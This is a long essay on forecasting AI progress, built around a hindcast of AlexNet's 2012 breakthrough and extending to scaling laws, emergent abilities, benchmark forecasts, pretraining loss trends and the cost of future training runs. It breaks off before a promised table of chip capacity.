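Trend lines have predicted costs better than one might expect. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. At each past date, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with later costs. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed proportion each time total production doubles, did best. Moore's law, in the general sense that cost falls by a fixed proportion each year, was close behind.

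The two laws give similar forecasts because production usually grew exponentially too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. A forecaster who checked the trend in GPU prices against the number of GPUs sold would therefore have gained little independent evidence.

In the study by Nagy and colleagues, a formula that combined both laws fitted past costs well, but its forecasts had large, inconsistent errors. An explanation of AlexNet adjusted until it fits 2012 could easily have the same problem.

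Forecasts can err in either direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes a test on six energy technologies in which every method tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. In another test, a trend fitted to transistor counts up to 2014 gave ranges that contained all the actual counts up to 2018.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such forecasts go wrong. They treat the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes every year by a steady amount plus a random shock of typical size K. To forecast τ years ahead, they extend the average of the last m yearly changes. The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is

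(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term in the bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the steady change, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The factor in front accounts for the added uncertainty from estimating K from the same few years.

A forecaster at the end of 2009 whose data started with the 8800 GTX of 2006 had only three yearly changes (m = 3). The formula then divides by zero, so the expected squared error is not finite. A year later m is 4, and for a forecast two years ahead the expected squared error is 3 × (2 + 1) × K² = 9K², which makes the typical error 3K. Based only on Nvidia's four top cards from 2006 to 2010, the estimated K is 0.57, because price-performance stayed the same in two of the four years and more than tripled in one. The typical error is therefore 3 × 0.57 = 1.7 on the logarithmic scale, or a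 factor of e^1.7 ≈ 5.5.

This overstates the uncertainty, because most of the variation comes from the dates of Nvidia's launches. The forecaster could instead borrow K from similar technologies with long records. Farmer and Lafond give 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, a type of computer memory. A borrowed K removes the penalty factor, but another adjustment is needed, because good and bad years tend to follow one another. Farmer and Lafond describe this with a number θ, and 0.63 matched the errors in their hindcasts best. The expected squared error becomes K² / (1 + θ²) times

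−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m).

With m = 4 and τ = 2 this comes to 4.1 K², an error of about 0.49 for transistors and 0.77 for DRAM. The table converts these errors into factors. (The formula is only approximate when m is this small.)

| Yearly changes in the record | Typical error, 2 years ahead | Typical error, 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 to 2.2 times | 2.8 to 5.0 times |
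| 20 | 1.5 to 2.0 times | 2.2 to 3.5 times |

The two-year forecast was too high by a factor of only 1.2. If the 2006–2010 trend had continued, Nvidia's best card would have offered 7.4 billion FLOP/s per dollar at the end of 2012. The GTX 680, released in March 2012 for $499, offered 6.2 billion.

Real errors might be somewhat larger than those in the table, because Farmer and Lafond tested 53 technologies after dropping 13 that had not improved significantly over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop. But even a fivefold error in price-performance moves a date by 5.8 years at 2.5 years per doubling, which is less than a tenfold error in training compute does. Hardware prices were the more predictable part of the forecast, and none of these studies tested how well anyone can predict accuracy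 from computation.

### Four dates, four probabilities

The probabilities here are illustrative, and a reasonable person could have chosen others.

At the end of 2006, the 8800 GTX had just gone on sale. Nvidia had announced CUDA but not released it, and graphics chips had given neural networks only modest speed-ups. Nobody held a large contest, and work on ImageNet had not begun. A forecaster might have given a 20% chance that somebody would hold a large enough contest by 2009, a 15% chance that a strong GPU-trained network would enter it, and a 20% chance that it would win, for a combined chance of 0.6%. Even a perfect forecast of GPU price-performance would not have raised this estimate much, because $1,000 would not buy a one-week training run until early 2010, after the forecast period had ended.

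Three years later ImageNet was public, and the Stanford team had shown that a single GPU could train a very large network in about a day. But hand-designed features still dominated work on photographs, and no GPU-trained network had yet taken the MNIST or CIFAR-10 record. A forecaster could have put the chance of a contest within three years at perhaps 80%. If a strong neural network entry then had a 30% chance of appearing, and a 30% chance of winning if it appeared, multiplying the three gives an overall probability of about 7%.

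By the end of 2011, GPU-trained networks had the lowest error rate on handwritten digits and had won the traffic-sign contest, and neural networks had cut errors on telephone speech by about a third. But a shallow method had retaken the record on CIFAR-10, and no team had entered a deep network in either of the first two ImageNet contests. The number of teams had also dropped from eleven to four, which was a reason to doubt that there would be a third contest. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance to another contest, a 75% chance to a strong deep-network entry if it was held, and a 50% chance to that entry winning would have put the chance of a deep-network win at 34%.

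In August 2012, that year's contest was already under way. The IDSIA group's committees of neural networks had broken records on several small-image tasks in February, and the Toronto group had reported in a July paper that a single network beat every published method on ImageNet's 2010 photographs. Three more contests were due within the window. The forecaster could have given probabilities of 99%, 95% and 90%, which multiply to about 85%.

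The last column of the table applies the correction for hindsight.

| Cutoff | Contest held | Strong entry | Entry wins | Probability | Corrected for hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2006 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 0.6% | 1% |
| End of 2009 | 80% | 30% | 30% | 7% | 4% |
| End of 2011 | 90% | 75% | 50% | 34% | 20% |
| August 2012 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 73% |

The overall forecast multiplies the probabilities of the three steps, so disagreements about each step compound. At the end of 2009, a pessimist who gave the steps probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15% would have arrived at an overall probability of 2%, while an optimist who gave them 90%, 50% and 50% would have arrived at 23%. At the end of 2011, a similar spread of estimates gives overall probabilities from about 12% to 60%.

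Predicting the year was harder. If the 34% estimate from the end of 2011 is spread evenly over three contests, 2012 gets about 11%, and probably less, because a team starting then would have needed months to get a network working. Even in August 2012, an outsider did not know whether the Toronto group would enter. A 60% chance that it would enter and a 75% chance that it would win if it did give a 45% chance of a win that autumn.

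### What moves the number most?

The July paper changes the forecast most, mainly because it tested the method on the right photographs. After the February results, a forecaster might have given the three steps probabilities of 95%, 85% and 65%, or 52% for all three together. The July paper raises that to 85%, which multiplies the odds by about five, while the February results had only doubled them.

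Most of the change between 2006 and 2009 comes from ImageNet, which made a suitable contest four times as likely. After 2009, the early wins matter more because they made both an entry and a victory more likely.

GPU prices have little effect on a forecast made at the end of 2011. If the cards had cost three times as much, the two used for AlexNet would have cost about $3,000, which many laboratories could still have afforded. If the higher price lowered the chance of a strong entry from 75% to 65%, the forecast would fall from 34% to 29%. Prices had mattered more a few years earlier, when they determined whether anyone could run the experiments.

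The four forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the rival that always gives 10%. A coin toss beats both with 0.25, but only because three of the four windows contain the same victory. If we also ask the question at the end of every year from 1999, when Nvidia popularised the term GPU, to 2008, and the forecaster gives 1% each time, the forecaster's average improves to 0.10. The rival's improves to 0.19, and the coin toss stays at 0.25.

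### Could a language model repeat the exercise?

Anyone who attempts this hindcast now already knows the result. A language model could in principle do it without that knowledge, but most current models learned from text that discusses AlexNet at length.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did much better on questions whose outcomes they had seen in training than on questions about later events. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap overall, with 91% closed on business questions and 33% on politics, perhaps because elections and similar events get so much coverage.

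Reading the model's reasoning would not reveal the problem either. Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others, although 98.8% of their written reasoning did not refer to later facts. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that such instructions fail because models cannot reliably judge when a piece of their knowledge became available. It proposes a separate program that checks each claim's date and lets only verified claims into the final forecast.

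Under the model of leakage in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), the distortion is largest for outcomes that surprised people and that the training text covers well. AlexNet meets both conditions, so it would be an especially bad test case for an LLM forecaster. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked knowledge moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the value it would have without leakage to the true outcome, which reduces the squared error by a share w(2 − w). For example, if an LLM's forecast for the end of 2011 would be 34% without leakage, and it recalls enough to move halfway to the truth, it gives 67%, and its squared error falls by 75%, from 0.44 to 0.11.

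Researchers often look for leaks by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. Four of the five leading models they tested failed it on questions whose answers could not have leaked, because models legitimately have more information about the period close to the cutoff.

The question can also reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that people who write questions about past events already know the outcome, and that search engines return later material despite date limits. Asking about a GPU-trained network in an image contest reveals the right chip, method and task. A fairer prompt would list a dozen possible breakthroughs, most of which did not happen.

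The cleanest solution is a model trained only on older text. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents such models for every year from 1999 to 2024, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) adds versions that people can chat with. The yearly series includes three of the four cutoffs. For August 2012, one would have to use the end-2011 model and add the important papers of 2012 to the prompt, because the end-2012 model's training text might mention AlexNet.

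These models are probably too weak. The first was trained on only 7 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 2000. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the 2024 version picks the sensible ending of a short passage only 44% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The paper's own larger model reaches 72%, but its series starts in 2013, as does the one in *DatedGPT* (2026), which is too late for forecasting a 2012 result.

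There seems to be enough old text to train a model with a 2011 cutoff. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens from before 1931, and they estimate that they could collect more than a trillion. A model with a 2011 cutoff could use all of this and 80 more years of writing. Keeping later text out is harder. Some details of the Second World War got into talkie despite filtering, because old documents can have wrong dates or modern introductions. A 2008 web page with a comment added in 2013 could be enough to spoil this hindcast.

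Researchers could then measure how much probability the model assigns to descriptions of different outcomes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) did this with 2,344 historical events and found that models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities changed little over time. For a model with a 2011 cutoff, researchers could compare the probability of a sentence in which a neural network wins the 2012 contest with that of one in which Fisher vectors win. They would have to vary the wording, since a model may assign a sentence a low probability simply because it contains rare words.

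A clean model might still predict the method better than the date. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested leading models on scientific advances made after their cutoffs. GPT-5.4 chose the right mechanism from four options 79% of the time, but all the models were close to chance at predicting whether an advance would occur, and all had difficulty predicting dates. Moravec's forecasts had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

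*Hakken* (2026) predicts discoveries from a graph of published scientific knowledge. Its accuracy fell as it forecast further ahead, in nearly the same way whether its training data ended in 1990, 2000 or 2010. The 2010 version would suit this case, but by then researchers had already published work linking GPUs, neural networks and image recognition. It was still uncertain how much the combination would improve recognition of ordinary photographs.

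Researchers would also learn little about a model's skill from its forecast for one contest. To judge whether a forecast of, say, 30% at the end of 2011 was good, they would have to ask the same model hundreds of other questions, including many about breakthroughs that people expected around 2011 but that never happened.

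## Have later jumps in AI capability been easier to predict?

Since 2012, researchers have learned to predict how accurately a language model will guess the next word of a text, given how much computation they use to train it. They are much worse at predicting which tasks the model will be able to do. GPU price trends help little with either forecast unless the forecaster also knows how fast training budgets will grow.

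### Training compute outran GPU prices

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 well-known AI systems. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, in line with Moore's law. After that it doubled about every six months, while GPU price-performance doubled only about every 2.5 years. Companies made up most of the difference by spending more to buy more chips and run them for longer.

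Over five years the gap is large:

- Training compute: 2^(5 / 0.5) = 2¹⁰, or 1,024 times
- Price-performance: 2^(5 / 2.5) = 2², or 4 times

A forecaster in 2012 who followed GPU prices and assumed constant budgets would have underestimated training compute in 2017 by a factor of 256. Extending the pre-2010 trend in training compute would have been hardly better, since it predicted an eightfold increase.

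Training compute for the largest projects grew even faster. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites an OpenAI estimate of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero took about 350,000 times AlexNet's training compute. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 680,000 times as much as AlexNet.

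The affordability formula, which assumes $1,000 of hardware and a week of training, gives the end of 2009 for AlexNet. GPT-3 took 680,000 times as much computation to train. That is 19.4 doublings, which at 2.5 years each puts GPT-3 in 2058. Almost all of the error comes from holding the budget at $1,000. Budgets had shrunk during Moravec's slow decades, but they grew after 2012 for a reason that could not have been predicted from hardware trends, which is that AlexNet and its successors persuaded companies that larger networks were worth paying for.

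### Predicting the loss

In pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text. The usual measure of its error is the loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If it always gives 25%, the loss is 1.39.

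In 2020 two papers from OpenAI showed that loss falls very regularly as training compute grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues established the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and Brown, Mann and colleagues extended it to GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. With C as the training compute in petaflop/s-days, the GPT-3 paper's formula for the loss L is

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048).

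For GPT-3, C is 3,640 and the formula gives a loss of 1.73. The table shows the loss for other amounts of computation and the typical probability (e^−L) that the model assigns to the right token.

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 36.4 | 2.16 | 12% |
| 364 | 1.94 | 14% |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 | 18% |
| 36,400 | 1.55 | 21% |

Ten times as much training compute lowers the loss by about a tenth. Halving the loss takes 2^(1 / 0.048), or nearly two million, times as much. That increase would take about ten years if training compute doubled every six months, and about 52 years if it came only from improvements in GPU price-performance.

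Anyone trying to forecast AlexNet had no comparable rule to use. The IDSIA group's results on digits and on CIFAR-10 had suggested different conclusions, and nobody had tested such a rule over many powers of ten.

The formula holds only for one way of training. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that researchers following the 2020 results had been making their networks too large and giving them too little text. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same training compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but had a quarter of the weights and trained on about four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60%, a difference that a curve based on training compute alone would not have shown.

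Better text has mattered more than better training recipes, at least in small experiments. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's published training recipes with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. By 2025, newer text had cut the computation needed for a given result 12-fold, and newer recipes had cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, whereas GPU price-performance, doubling every 2.5 years, improved about fivefold. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, around a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's total, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, so the proportions may differ for large models.

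### What GPT-3's loss did not reveal

GPT-3 had 117 times as many weights as GPT-2. Gwern had expected the gains to fade at around 100 billion weights, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and its loss stayed close to the forecast curve. Its abilities were more surprising. GPT-3 could follow instructions and pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls "unpredicted" meta-learning. Gwern saw nothing in the scores on standard language tests that would have led anyone to expect the range of GPT-3's writing. The essay asks how one could predict which abilities would emerge as the loss fell further, but offers no method for doing so.

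Ability can rise much faster than loss falls, as results on three-digit addition show. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes. The second largest, with 13 billion weights, got fewer than 10% of the sums right, while the largest, GPT-3, got about 80%. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens, and training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so the smaller one used 6 × 13 billion × 300 billion = 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 270 petaflop/s-days. The formula gives it a loss of 1.96, compared with 1.73 for GPT-3, so a 12% drop in loss came with at least an eightfold rise in correct answers.

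Years later, one of the OpenAI researchers who built GPT-4.5 made the same distinction. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among those researchers, quotes one as calling test loss predictable but the intelligence that comes with a lower loss "mysterious".

### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, one of the paper's examples, smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores rose sharply at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the rise came at about 10²³ FLOP.

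Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is right with probability p⁴:

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% |
| 56% | 10% |
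| 75% | 32% |
| 95% | 81% |

When a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, steady improvement on individual digits looks like sudden improvement in arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent cases of sudden improvement in BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks, were measured with one of two scores that give no credit for a near miss. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement became smooth. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them all-or-nothing.

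This explains a good deal, but it does not make such jumps easy to forecast. In the table, a rise in whole-answer accuracy from 10% to 81% still requires digit accuracy to go from 56% to 95%, which is a large change for roughly 14 times more training compute. A forecaster would have had to measure partial credit in the small models, guess the shape of that curve, and convert it back into whole-answer accuracy. People also usually need the whole answer. A program with one wrong line may not run, so a jump in the all-or-nothing score can be a real jump in usefulness even if the partial-credit score was improving gradually.

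I think the dispute is mostly about whether some measure of capability improves smoothly, but a forecaster needs to know before the jump which measure to use.

### From small models to large ones

Some forecasts of task performance have worked well. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation, and its success rate on a set of short programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. But the report also describes a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

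Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted a large model's accuracy on a test in two steps. They used small models to predict the large model's loss on the right answers, then used that loss to predict its accuracy. The small models required 1% of the computation of the large ones, and on four multiple-choice tests the predictions were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy.

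These four tests may not be typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results on a wider range of tasks and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. It also found that small changes in the experimental set-up could completely change the pattern of improvement.

Multiple-choice tests illustrate the difficulty. If the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 20% to 30%, its loss on that answer falls. The model will now choose correctly if the most likely wrong answer has a probability of 25%, but not if it has a probability of 35%. A forecast of the loss on right answers doesn't include the probabilities of wrong answers, so it isn't enough to predict which answer the model will choose.

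Training after pretraining adds a larger complication. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers used this heavily from 2024 to make "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

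Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much recent progress pretraining loss does not explain. He modeled the index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, using their pretraining loss and release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best of these models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (35% to 75%, allowing for uncertainty) would have continued without any improvement in loss. The fit is close, but it uses models that had already been released, so it does not test a forecast.

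### How forecasters have fared on benchmarks

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 2022. He reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
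| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising deliberately altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.1% |

The two language forecasts were much too low, and a perfect forecast of computing power would not have corrected them. The MMLU score came from Chinchilla, which used no more computation than Gopher. The MATH score came from Google's Minerva, an existing language model trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Its final answer to each problem was the most common of many attempts. Without these changes, the same model scored 8.8%.

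Forecasts with longer horizons erred in the same direction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave probabilities for AI results up to 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both achieved this in July 2025. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance, and experts a 21.4% chance, to the scores that models had reached by then on the MATH benchmark.

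One forecast of AI capabilities for 2026 looked too low within weeks. The AI evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In January, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. In February, METR's estimate for its successor was already about 12 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, raised her forecast for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

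The method was sensible, and the result shows how much depends on the choice of trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes a change in the doubling time from seven months to about three and a half. Starting from five hours in late November 2025 and extending the trend by 13 months gives

- 5 × 2^(13 / 7) ≈ 18 hours at the older rate
- 5 × 2^(13 / 3.5) ≈ 66 hours at the newer one.

Cotra had chosen a figure slightly above the first. The February measurement had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

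Forecasts of practical work based on benchmark scores have tended to be too high, so a forecaster can underestimate progress on a benchmark and still overestimate how useful a high-scoring model will be. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap comes from measuring different things, because tasks from daily work are messier than METR's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index.

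### The 2026 drop in OpenAI's loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its private codebase that the models had not seen in training. Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this loss is key to understanding progress in AI. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with later models below 0.8.

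Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and less than one at the second.

OpenAI has not published the training compute behind each point, so we can only roughly check whether an input curve predicted this. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. For a rough comparison, we assume that OpenAI's training compute has doubled every six months since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and that GPT-3's exponent of 0.048 also applies to this code. The second column below shows the resulting loss, and the third follows Cotra and Denain's slopes from the same starting point.

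| Date | Steady scaling | Fitted slopes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| February 2026 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| November 2026 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

On these assumptions, the three years of slow progress were the unusual period, and OpenAI nearly caught up in 2026. The close agreement in the last row is partly luck, because the exponent comes from different text and much older models, and better training methods should have lowered the loss further.

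In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) reaches a similar reading from public reports. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have combined that research with computing capacity it already had, in a few successively larger training runs. gw is not certain of this explanation, but prefers it unless someone offers a better one. If it is right, the drop in loss resembles 2012, when the hardware was also available before anyone used it well. Forecasters could have used a scaling law to estimate roughly how far the loss would fall, but not the month in which OpenAI's engineers would fix their problems.

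The shape of the curve might also be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may affect the comparison. Newer models may also train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov found that this made little difference for the models in his sample, whose losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated.

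Even an exact forecast of the loss would have missed much of what OpenAI achieved. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in between came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) likewise writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic.

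### Two speed-ups in Epoch AI's index

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. According to Epoch AI's newsletter two days later, it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above both the previous record of 169 and the earlier trend. Ivanov cites Epoch AI's figure of 16.6 points a year for that trend, so the five-point gain over the previous record equals about 0.3 years of progress. The jump would be even smaller under AI Impacts' method, which subtracts the time since the previous record. By comparison, AlexNet was three to six years ahead.

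A larger change had come earlier, in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three of them, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as others. The fourth measure was based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. It cannot fully separate the causes of the speedup, because developers expanded reinforcement learning, used more computation on each answer and had models write out their reasoning, all within a few months.

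In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist breaks the index down by company. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Many people attribute the second change to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the same gain from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, the combined index makes the field appear to accelerate repeatedly, although each company has sped up only once.

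A curve of pretraining compute would have missed the change of slope, because the new compute went into reinforcement learning. Someone who knew this could have done better. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* includes an argument that spending on reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with pretraining. On this argument, the extra growth would stop once the two were about equal, and the episode would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. This is a forecast from an input, although it explains an acceleration that people had already noticed. METR's 12-hour estimate in February 2026 suggests that fast progress lasted longer than the argument implied, but the confidence interval is wide.

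AI's own contribution to research is even harder to extrapolate. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that it had already roughly doubled the pace of progress. Davidson thinks progress also accelerated partly because it became easier, as it did with reinforcement learning. If so, even a forecast based on accurate counts of chips and researchers would have underestimated how fast progress would be.

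### FrontierMath's hardest problems

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

In those 14 months, GPU price-performance would have improved by a factor of 1.4 if it doubled every 2.5 years, and training compute would have grown by a factor of 5 if it doubled every six months. To predict a rise from 5% to 97.6% from either figure, a forecaster would also have needed a rule relating compute to the share of problems solved, and the Tier 4 scores in July 2025 were too low to fit one. Percentages also exaggerate how sudden the change was, because when a benchmark's problems are similarly difficult, a fairly small gain in ability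 takes it from mostly unsolved to mostly solved.

In hindsight, pretraining loss does correspond to the mathematical results. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, responded to the chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

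OpenAI has forecast "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate since February 2026, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months, so the date is easy to check. But the forecast doesn't specify a task or score, so almost any impressive result would fit it.

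## Do the conditions that made 2012 sudden still hold?

The history up to 2012 suggests that progress can be sudden when computation keeps getting cheaper but nobody tries a method that could make good use of it on a large scale. The first group to try the method seriously then gains several years of progress at once, and the size of the jump depends on how long the method went untried after people could afford it. AlexNet roughly fits this pattern. It came two and a half to six years after $1,000 first bought the necessary speed, and AI Impacts put it three to six years ahead of the earlier trend. But this is a single case, and the match could easily be luck.

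A repeat of 2012 would need spare hardware and a promising method that the hardware's owners had ignored. Spare hardware is much scarcer now, relative to what the leaders already use. Neglected methods are harder to count because there is no record of untried ideas.

### Room above the largest training runs

A team that wanted a hundred times Krizhevsky's computing power in 2012 needed about $100,000 worth of graphics cards, which many research grants would have covered. The same step is now out of reach. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or a billion times AlexNet's training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of such runs by dividing the FLOP by what a rented chip actually does in an hour and multiplying by the hourly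 price. For an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, Grok 4 comes to

5 × 10²⁶ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $0.9 billion.

A run ten times as large would cost about $9 billion, and one a hundred times as large about $94 billion. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the larger run would take more than two years of the company's entire computing budget, including the part that serves customers.

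Counting chips instead of dollars gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading laboratories used at the end of 2025, measured in H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at that date were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, or 12 million if new chips take longer to install. The table shows the largest run each group of chips could complete in 90 days at 30% utilisation.

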